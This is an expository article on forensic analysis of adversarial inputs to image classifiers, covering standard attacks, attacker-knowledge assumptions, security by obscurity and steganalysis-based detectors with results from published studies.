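# Forensic analysis of neural classifiers: detecting and recovering from adversarial inputs with the victim model held fixed

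## What is an adversarial input, and what does a forensic analyzer do about it?

An adversarial input is an input, most often an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a trained classifier mislabel it. A forensic analyzer is a separate program that detects whether an input is adversarial. Some analyzers also estimate the label the input would have had before the alteration. In passive analysis, the analyst does not modify the classifier under attack, called the victim classifier, and consults it only as a reference.

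The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that one could change a deep network's prediction at will by making an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early known instances of such attacks to 1988, in work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when two groups of researchers demonstrated adversarial examples for spam filters. The image case is strange because a person may see no difference between the original and the altered version, which can seem "two identical pictures" (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

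### How a small change moves a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A 28-by-28 greyscale image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. Colour needs three values per pixel, so a 32-by-32 photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard test collection, has 3,072. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers and outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write $Z(x)$ for the logits, $F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x))$ for the class scores and $C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$ for the label, which is the class with the highest score.

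The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The label changes when the margin shrinks to zero and another class then scores highest, even if the picture has barely changed.

An attacker who can compute the network's gradients can easily find such a change. Training uses gradients to calculate how the loss (a measure of error) responds to each weight. The attacker uses the same method to calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, then nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the loss.

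*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why changes too small to see can be enough to fool a classifier. The model's score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, so adding an alteration $\eta$ shifts it by $w^\top \eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the attacker gets the largest shift by giving every entry size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight. The shift is then $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with $n = 3{,}072$, weights of size 0.05 and a change of 0.01 per value, the score moves by about 1.5, which can easily decide between two classes. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by about 0.03. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the alteration, and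 it grows with the number of pixels.

In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the output of the network GoogLeNet changed from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this example. Linearity may not be the full explanation. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on features that predict the label well but do not match human perception.

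### The budget, the goal and the access

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, give the usual formal statement. For an input $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, the attacker looks for an alteration $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max f(x+\delta) \neq \arg\max f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

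The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. It means nothing until one says how to measure the size of $\delta$, and researchers use three measures, or norms:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

If an attacker brightens all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01, the change has an $L_0$ norm of 784, an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.01 and an $L_2$ norm of 0.28. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, all three norms equal 1. The first change is therefore far larger under $L_0$ but far smaller under the other two norms. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. Perturbation budgets also don't carry over from one dataset to another. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 per pixel on MNIST, where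 the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digit after the change.

Real attackers don't have to stay within these budgets. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the system had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimization. We can infer little about this kind of evasion from results on small-norm alterations.

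An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, which is harder. Someone who only wants to avoid face recognition can use an untargeted attack, but someone who wants a face-recognition gate to admit them as a specific employee needs a targeted one.

Attacks also differ in the access they require. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the scores or just the label. Gray-box access falls in between; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks can still be practical. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against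 the original classifier.

Five attacks recur throughout the research on detection:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ on every pixel, $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$, where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the true label.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, repeats smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each.
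- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the classifier as if it were linear near the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label flips.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the size of the alteration plus a penalty that pushes the classifier towards the target label.
- A universal perturbation, from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), is one fixed pattern that fools the classifier when added to most natural images.

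DeepFool and PGD leave different kinds of evidence. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so the altered image tends to have a small margin. On GoogLeNet, its alterations averaged about 0.2% of the image's $L_2$ norm. PGD continues past the boundary until its budget runs out, so the classifier may give the wrong label a very high score.

### Detection, recovery and the word "passive"

*Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020) describes the analyzer's two possible jobs as functions. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of labels. A detection analyzer is a function $\mathcal{F}_d : \mathcal{X} \to \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$ that classifies an input as attacked or not. A recovery analyzer is a function $\mathcal{F}_r : \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ that outputs a label. In the paper's forensic setting,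 the attacker has access to the victim but does not know that the analyzer exists.

Both functions are defined relative to a particular victim. An image that fools one network may be harmless to another, so whether it is adversarial depends on the classifier. Recovery aims to restore the label the victim gave the clean image, so if that label was wrong, a perfect recovery analyzer returns the wrong label.

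Zhang, Chang and Lee call an analyzer passive when it treats the victim as a reference and does not modify it. They propose a proactive alternative, which changes the victim in advance so that attacks leave traces that are easier to spot. Image forensics has an older, similar vocabulary. *ReliaGuard* (2026) describes passive methods as working "solely from intrinsic traces in the received image", such as the residual noise of a camera model or inconsistent compression. Active methods prepare the file beforehand, typically by embedding a watermark. *Deepfake Media Forensics* (2024) distinguishes the two by timing, with passive techniques starting once the forgery is in circulation and active ones acting before then.

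The parallel with image forensics is useful but loose. There, the file is left untouched and may be all the analyst has, whereas here the model is left untouched and the analyst can run it as often as needed. The word "passive" is also used inconsistently. Al-Afandi and Horváth, in *Class Retrieval of Adversarial Attacks*, apply it to defences that retrain or redesign the network, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

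For example, the victim might give a clean image of a handwritten 7 a score of 0.92 for "7" (the scores here are invented). An attacker then alters the image with a targeted PGD attack. The altered image is still plainly a 7 to a person, but the victim now gives it 0.81 for "3" and 0.15 for "7", and so labels it "3". The detection analyzer flags the altered image as adversarial, perhaps by comparing the victim's response to it with the response to slightly changed copies. The recovery analyzer then outputs "7".

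Each step can fail, and the failures compound. If detection catches 90% of attacked images and recovery is right for 80% of those, only 72% end up with their original label. False alarms can also cause errors. The recovery algorithm of Al-Afandi and Horváth rules out the victim's current label, on the assumption that the detector is perfect. If the detector flags a clean image that the victim labelled correctly, the algorithm must return a wrong label.

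Some designers therefore stop at detection. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues refuse any flagged input and use a fallback instead, such as a human reviewer for uploaded pictures, a second factor for a login, or a safe stop for a vehicle. Al-Afandi and Horváth counter that flagging an object as suspect still leaves it unclear how a self-driving car should act. Which view is right seems to depend on whether an adequate fallback exists and how quickly it can respond.

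### Counting hits and false alarms

A detection analyzer's true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Most analyzers compute a suspicion score for each input and flag those above a threshold, so both rates depend on where the owner sets the threshold.

For example, the analyzer might give five adversarial images scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five clean images scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

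| Threshold | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here, the adversarial image scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

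An analyzer with a good AUC can still be unusable, because attacks are usually rare. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial and the owner picks the middle threshold, the analyzer catches 8 of them but also flags 1,998 clean images.

The attacker cares instead about the overall attack success rate, which is the share of all attempts that both fool the classifier and escape detection. If 90 of 100 attempts fool the victim and the analyzer flags 80% of those, the remaining 18 give a rate of 18%.

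### Why leave the classifier alone?

The alternative to forensic analysis is to repair the victim model, which its owner sometimes cannot do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues consider a traffic-sign classifier in a car, a filter for uploaded images, and a system that controls access by face or voice, and they treat each model as fixed at deployment. If a product has passed a safety approval, any change to the weights may require a new one. Other owners lack the means to retrain because they got the model from someone else. NIST notes that organizations increasingly rely on pre-trained models, and that cloud services let customers submit queries and receive predictions. These cloud customers also cannot use the many analyzers that need the victim's gradients, including those of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues.

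Owners who could change the model may decide not to, because the defenses can be expensive, reduce accuracy or slow down predictions. The standard repair is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the network the correct labels for them. NIST calls it expensive and says that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data, though on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues saw the clean error fall from 0.94% to 0.84%. Adversarial training has worked less well on harder tasks. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues in 2017 classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks, and they found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, needs hundreds to thousands of runs of the network for each prediction, which is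 too slow for use in a car.

A separate analyzer avoids these drawbacks, and Al-Afandi and Horváth point out that its owner can update it without retraining the classifier. But the victim's weaknesses also weaken the analyzer. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, one detector from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues caught at least 99% of attacks at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 but also flagged 93.6% of clean images. When they adversarially trained the victim first, the false positive rate fell to 32.2%.

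## What is the attacker assumed not to know, and when is that realistic?

A passive analyzer relies on a gap in the attacker's knowledge and does not make the victim classifier harder to fool. In the forensic setting of Zhang, Chang and Lee, the attacker may have black-box or white-box access to the victim, but does not know that someone will then analyze the input forensically.

The attacker may have a complete copy of the classifier but is assumed to be unaware of any check that comes after it. An attacker who merely suspects such a check falls outside this assumption, even with no idea of how the check works, because suspicion is enough to justify precautions. For example, the attacker could choose an attack that leaves a larger margin, in case the analyzer looks for small ones.

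### The insurance website

Zhang, Chang and Lee give the example of an insurance company whose website runs a classifier on customers' photographs. A customer can try many photographs and see the classifier's verdict on each before submitting one final version. The analyzer examines only that final version.

Suppose a customer wants a website to label a scratched car door as severe damage. The website labels the first photograph "minor", so the customer changes some pixels and uploads the edited version, repeating this until the website labels the 300th version "severe". The customer then files a claim with that version, and the analyzer examines it. Because all 300 labels came from the victim classifier, the customer has tuned the image against the classifier but not against the analyzer.

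This assumption is realistic only if the company conceals the check and applies it only to the final input, and if the result does not reach the customer in time to be useful. A real system may meet only some of these conditions.

If the company announces that it screens photographs for tampering, it loses concealment but may keep the other two. The customer can build some likely analyzers from published papers and search for an image that passes both the classifier and all of these analyzers. But the customer still can't test that image against the company's own analyzer before filing the claim.

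Restricting the check to the final input matters because, if the company checked every upload and acted on the results, an attacker could learn from which uploads were blocked. Analyzing every attempt in secret would not help the attacker, and the company might learn a lot from 300 nearly identical photographs. Checking every upload would also produce more false alarms. If an analyzer has a false positive rate of 5% and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one picture from 64% of honest customers who upload 20.

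The timing of the result may matter most. If the website rejected flagged images immediately, the attacker would learn the analyzer's yes-or-no answer for every upload. Such answers are enough for the "decision-based" attacks that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST report cited above. These attacks find adversarial inputs from the predicted labels alone.

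*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the records of a 2021 contest in which attackers could use such feedback to evade phishing detectors. Contestants had 42 days to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages without changing how they looked. They could query the detectors as often as they liked, and each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. One of these teams was a single person, who finished on day 12. The contest was easier than probing an analyzer that only answers yes or no, but it shows that a detector may offer little protection once attackers can query it freely.

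Zhang, Chang and Lee concede that a hidden step does not suit many applications. For those applications, they describe the integrated setting, in which the attacker can access the classifier and analyzer as one model.

### Access to the analyzer

In the second version of their paper, Zhang, Chang and Lee rate the attacker's access to the analyzer and to the victim separately. Other researchers describe similar attackers in different terms, and some call the analyzer a "detector" or an "inspector".

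| Access to the analyzer | What the attacker can do | Usual names for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prepare inputs against the victim alone | Unaware, defence-unaware, non-adaptive, zero-knowledge |
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see whether the analyzer flags them | Aware, defence-aware, adaptive |
| White-box | Read the analyzer's parameters and use them in the attack | Aware, defence-aware, adaptive, perfect-knowledge |

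The names match the levels only roughly, because someone can know about an analyzer without having access to it. Zhang, Chang and Lee classify one attacker without such access as adaptive. This attacker knows something about the task and has data similar to the victim's training data, so they can prepare inputs on a substitute model and hope they transfer. Only an attacker who has no access to the analyzer and doesn't know it exists fits the forensic setting.

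The term "zero-knowledge" can also mislead, because the attacker may know everything about the victim. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose "gray-box" attacker closely matches the "white-box" attacker of another. They want researchers to drop the "box" terms, speak of perfect, limited or zero knowledge, and say which component they mean. In their example, an attacker who knows the model perfectly but knows nothing about the preprocessing has limited knowledge of the system. By the same reasoning, a forensic attacker who knows everything about the victim also has limited knowledge of the system, not zero knowledge.

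Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine-learning system, and they include in this category adaptive attacks, which take the system's defences into account. Under that definition, an attacker who knows every weight of the victim but does not know about the analyzer is not a white-box attacker. Readers of a detection paper that reports good results against "white-box attacks" should therefore check whether the attacker could see the analyzer or only the classifier. This check matters because, according to Zhang, Chang and Lee, researchers have evaluated many detection methods in the non-adaptive setting.

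### Kerckhoffs's principle

The traditional objection to relying on an attacker's ignorance dates from the 19th century. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recounts that Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about secure military communication, held that a truly secure system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its whole design. Cryptographers follow this principle by publishing their algorithms and keeping only the keys secret.

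*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to machine learning. Its guiding rule is to assume that the attacker knows completely how the defence works. According to the paper, it is unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. A defence may still rely on a secret if the defender can justify it. The owner should be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker who can query the system should not be able to extract it.

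The existence of an analyzer does poorly on both tests. An owner can replace a leaked key but can't make customers forget that photographs undergo a check. Even if the owner switched to a different analyzer, attackers would still know that there was one. Attackers can also extract the secret, because any visible consequence of the check can reveal it. If the classifier accepts a photograph and the company then rejects the claim, or takes three weeks over a claim that normally takes a day, the customer has reason to suspect another step. Attackers can learn the methods too, since researchers publish analyzers and often their code.

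One compromise is to publish the detection method but keep a key secret. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) describes a network that outputs a code vector for each input. The owner treats an input as adversarial if its vector is not close enough to any class's signature. Attackers may know the algorithm, but they would have to choose among an exponential number of possible keys. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) similarly assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, has the training data and can observe the classifier's output for any input, but has no direct access to the secret block. Both papers consider only such gray-box attackers. The secret can be replaced, but a designer still has to test whether attackers can extract it by querying the system.

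The field's history is another reason for caution. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have repeatedly published defences tested against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks have then broken them. They want every evaluation to include strong adaptive attacks. Inadequate testing has been as much a problem for detection methods as for other defences.

The case for secrecy is weaker, but it has some support. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) agrees with the consensus against secrecy, but finds fairly few detailed sources on the subject. It notes that the usual arguments concern economics and human behaviour rather than computer science, and calls for firmer theoretical or empirical foundations for them. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. It observes that if defenders must withstand attackers who can probe freely, security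 looks like a game biased towards the attacker. But it concedes that practical efforts at obscurity have followed no discernible method.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* argues that Kerckhoffs's warning applies to obscurity as the main protection, but much less to obscurity as one measure among many. This distinction seems to resolve much of the dispute. Openness also does not oblige anyone to disclose every detail. An insurer that already inspects cars, compares claims and checks customers' histories loses little by adding a hidden analyzer, but if it dropped those checks because it had the analyzer, it would be relying on a secret it may not be able to keep.

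Apruzzese and colleagues published their argument with an anonymous reviewer over this question. The reviewer accepted defences that hold against an attacker who can only send queries, but called it unreasonable to rely on defences that work only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that robustness to attackers with perfect knowledge would be better, but that a defence that works against a less informed attacker is useful if such an attacker is likely in reality. They argued that reviewers should not reject a paper just for studying such a defence.

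The reply justifies research on the forensic setting but does not fully answer the reviewer. Because the owner controls access to the model, an attacker may be limited to queries for years. But an attacker who is unaware of the analyzer can learn about it in an afternoon, by reading about it or by wondering why a claim failed. An owner therefore needs to ask how long attackers will stay unaware of the analyzer, as well as how many are unaware now.

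### What real attackers seem to know

Nobody appears to have measured how many attackers know about analyzers. Existing evidence covers related questions, such as what access outsiders get and which techniques they use.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that third parties could both access the model and submit inputs, which is what a white-box evasion attack needs. Dropping the requirement for model access raised the share to 34.6%. About 37% of respondents allowed no queries, around 16% allowed fewer than 100, and around 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range used by most of the black-box attack papers in the comparison.

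These figures suggest that an attacker who knows all the weights, as the forensic setting permits, is uncommon. They don't measure whether attackers expect a further check, but 7.4% of respondents said that outsiders could submit inputs without seeing the outputs. An attacker facing such a system would struggle to learn about the classifier, let alone about a hidden analyzer.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe commercial systems that come close to this. They call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users may not know whether anything happened, when, or why. One example is Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers that look for automated behaviour, illegitimate access, unusual activity and finally prohibited content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. A separate component then chooses a response, such as a ban, a puzzle to solve, or waiting to see what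 happens, and spammers may get different responses to the same input. This makes it hard for them to learn from failure, though they do know in this account that a detection system exists. The evidence therefore supports the assumption that attackers lack useful feedback much better than the assumption that they don't know about the detection system.

The same paper examines whether real attackers use adversarial inputs. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but a search for "evasion" returned 2 and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. The paper also examines the phishing pages mentioned in the previous section, on which a commercial detector had been uncertain. Of the 100 evasive pages selected, 25 changed the style of the company's name and 23 blurred the logo. Some left out both the name and the logo. These changes are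 easy to make and require no knowledge of a network's gradients.

The researchers in that study saw only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. A strong gradient attack can make a classifier confident in the wrong answer, and the sample would have excluded any such page. The researchers note that it is extremely hard to prove whether an evasive page came from an optimization or an educated guess, and they suggest that forensic techniques might eventually help. In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

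*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews allegedly real-world cases, most of them from a list kept by the research organization MITRE, and notes that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks directly on cloud services and found them less effective than research papers had reported. On network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that a real attacker has no access to the deployed model's gradients, and that outsiders are not meant to query such systems. It also claims that no one has seen a real attacker use gradients to evade detection, but it relies on evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues that is now about four years old.

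Whether it is realistic to assume that attackers don't know about the analyzer depends on the small group who compute adversarial inputs, because those are the inputs most analyzers look for. An attacker who blurs a logo is probably unaware of the analyzer, but isn't making that kind of input. Attackers who compute adversarial inputs have probably read some of the research, or use tools written by someone who has, and the same research describes detectors. They are likely more aware of detectors than the average attacker, though none of these studies measures by how much.

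A sensible evaluation would report results for both kinds of attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues praise the designers of FlowLens, a system that identifies which websites people visit from their network traffic, for doing this. The designers first found that people who did not know the system existed failed to evade it, then tested it against an attacker with more knowledge and ability. Results for oblivious attackers are still useful because attacks that require little knowledge are more likely to occur.

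### Repeated attempts and what follows a flag

Even if attackers never learn how the analyzer works, they may be able to try again. Suppose the analyzer catches 90% of adversarial inputs and every input the attacker submits fools the victim. The second assumption is realistic in the forensic setting, since the attacker can test each input on the classifier first. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ gets through is

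$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

The chance that at least one attempt gets past the analyzer is 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. To keep that chance below 10% over ten attempts, the analyzer would have to catch about 99% of attempts.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. In an extreme case, the analyzer might catch every input made with nine of ten attack methods and miss every input made with the tenth. An attacker who picks one method at random and sticks to it then has a 10% chance of success, however often they try. Switching methods raises that chance, and an attacker who learns from each rejection may do better than the formula suggests. The defender can learn too. In an online discussion reprinted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, who led AI work at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool whose attacks are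 diverse and share no obvious marks, rather than the optimization.

The owner's response to a flag may matter more than a few extra points of accuracy. If the insurer only rejects the photograph, the customer can still make all ten attempts. If it closes the account at the first flag, the chance of any success falls back to 10%, or to 27% if the customer has three accounts under different names.

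Penalties also change the incentives. Let $G$ be the gain from a successful attempt and $L$ the loss from being caught. With a 90% chance of being caught and no other costs, an attempt is worthwhile only if $0.1G > 0.9L$, or $G > 9L$. A penalty above $1,000 would therefore deter an attacker who makes this calculation from filing a false claim worth $9,000. With no penalty, any gain justifies an attempt. This reasoning assumes that the attacker knows the odds, but an attacker who is unaware of the analyzer does not. Because a hidden check cannot deter such attackers, even if it catches them, an owner who wants deterrence has to give up some secrecy.

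The owner also can't punish people based on a flag alone. When attacks are rare, most of the customers the analyzer flags may be honest, so someone has to investigate before the company closes accounts or calls the police.

An insurer can usually accept that delay, which also keeps the result from the attacker for longer. A face-recognition gate has to respond immediately, so the person in front of it learns the outcome at once. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, including some that used masks and deepfakes. In systems like that, attackers can easily discover that a check exists, and many can try again.

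Later audits fit the forensic setting better. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. An analyzer designed to detect small pixel changes would not be expected to flag a wig. But if a fraudster had used adversarial photographs and the service had kept them, investigators could have run the analyzer on them later. By then the fraudster could no longer have changed the photographs, even after learning that the analyzer existed.

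## Can tampering be seen in the input alone?

The simplest analyzers examine only the image and never run the victim classifier. An owner can put one in front of several classifiers, and an investigator can still use it after the victim has gone out of service. Changes that people can't see may still be easy to measure, and by 2017 researchers who look for hidden messages in images had been measuring such changes for years. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) nevertheless judged that image statistics alone were unlikely to separate adversarial inputs from legitimate ones, because the alterations are so hard to perceive.

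### Pixels that disagree with their neighbours

Steganography hides a message in an image by slightly changing its pixel values, and steganalysis detects such messages. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, argue that steganalysis should also reveal adversarial inputs, since an attacker also makes small changes to individual pixels. In an ordinary image, a pixel's value is usually close to an estimate made from the surrounding pixels. Changing the pixel tends to move its value away from that estimate.

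An attacker who is unaware of the detector may be easier to catch than a steganographer. A steganographer tries to keep altered images statistically indistinguishable from untouched ones, while the attacker only tries to push an image across the classifier's boundary, often as far as the perturbation budget allows. Larger changes make the correct label harder to defend but leave a larger trace. Schöttle and colleagues therefore expected steganalysis to work best on the attacks that classifiers are least able to resist.

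They borrowed an early steganalysis filter, which predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$\hat{x}_i = (K * x)_i, \qquad K = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The prediction is half the sum of the four side neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of the four corners. For example, take this patch, with brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

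$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 102 & 104 \\ 101 & 103 & 105 \\ 102 & 104 & 106 \end{pmatrix}$$

The side neighbours add up to 412, and so do the corners. The prediction is 206 − 103 = 103, which is the value in the centre. If an attacker raises the centre to 111, the prediction stays at 103, and the residual (the actual value minus the predicted one) is 8.

The analyzer then takes a weighted average of the residuals over all $n$ pixels:

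$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i w_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i), \qquad w_i \propto \frac{1}{5 + \sigma_i^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the neighbouring pixels, so busy regions, where predictions are poor, count for less. In the patch above, the variance is 3.75. With a weight of 1/8.75, the altered pixel adds 0.91 to the sum. In a patch of foliage with a variance of 400, the same residual would add 0.02.

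The weights also stop the residuals from cancelling. Raising one pixel by 8 raises its residual by 8, lowers the residuals of its four side neighbours by 4 each, and raises those of its four corner neighbours by 2 each. With equal weights, these changes would sum to zero.

The analyzer flags an image if $\hat{p}$ exceeds a threshold. Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the largest value they found among 50,000 MNIST training images, so that it produced no false alarms on those images. They then ran PGD attacks with budgets from 0.01 to 0.50 against two networks from Mądry and colleagues, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The filter raised no false alarms in any of the tests, and it caught these shares of the adversarial digits:

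| Budget ($L_\infty$) | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

Larger changes produce larger residuals, which explains why detection improves down each column. The difference between the columns is more surprising, because the filter doesn't use either network. According to Schöttle and colleagues, first tests suggested that attacks on the adversarially trained network change pixels more homogeneously, and so stay closer to the filter's predictions. In the patch, for example, raising all nine pixels by 8 also raises the prediction by 8, so the residual stays at zero. But raising and lowering them by 8 in a checkerboard pattern produces a residual of 32 in the centre.

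In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that alterations against ordinary networks contain more fine detail than those against adversarially trained networks, which vary more gradually across the image. The performance of a detector that examines only the input can therefore still depend on how the victim model was trained.

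Schöttle and colleagues also combined the two defences, with the network classifying whatever the filter didn't remove. With the adversarially trained network, overall accuracy stayed at 96% or above for every budget, because the network resisted the small alterations and the filter caught the large ones. With the ordinary network, which is the only option for an owner who can't retrain the victim, accuracy fell as low as about 50%.

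MNIST is a favourable test for this filter. Most of each image is plain black, so for a background pixel the prediction and variance are both zero, the weight is at its maximum, and any speck stands out. The budgets are also large. A budget of 0.10 is about 25 brightness levels out of 255, while tests on colour photographs often allow 8 or fewer. At a budget of 0.05, about 13 levels, the filter caught nothing even on digits, partly because the threshold is cautious and a single odd training image can raise it for all the others.

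### From digits to photographs

*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea to photographs from ImageNet, with the network VGG-16 as the victim. It uses two established sets of steganalysis features. SPAM takes the differences between adjacent pixels in eight directions and records how likely each difference is to follow the ones before it, which gives 686 numbers per image. The Spatial Rich Model (SRM) uses 45 pixel predictors and counts how often particular residuals, or prediction errors, occur side by side, which gives 34,671 numbers. A conventional classifier then learns from labelled examples which numbers indicate an attack.

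Against FGSM with a budget of only 2 brightness levels, SRM correctly identified 97.6% of clean images and 97.9% of adversarial ones. The figures were 94.5% and 94.9% for DeepFool, and 88.1% and 90.9% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Liu and colleagues raised the Carlini-Wagner figures to 92.3% and 93.4% by giving more weight to the pixels that an attack would probably change, but they had to use the victim model to estimate which pixels those were. They note that their method works less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. SRM needs many pixels to estimate its counts, whereas the simple filter benefits from a blank background.

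These results depend on the owner knowing which attack to expect, since Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each. They suggest deploying a series of detectors for the mainstream attacks, but false alarms would then accumulate. The SRM detectors for FGSM, its iterative version (both at the 2-level budget), DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner wrongly flagged 2.4%, 3.3%, 5.6% and 11.9% of clean images, respectively. If an owner ran all four and acted on any flag, the combined false positive rate would be at least 11.9% and could reach 23%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

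In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) could not reproduce the SRM results. They attacked a newer network, EfficientNet-b0, and set each detector to flag 5% of clean images. SRM caught 65% to 80% of adversarial images, depending on the attack. They suggest that subtler attacks or rounding may explain the difference. Many attack algorithms produce fractional pixel values, but a saved image contains whole numbers, so a detector trained on unrounded images could be relying on traces that a real file would not contain.

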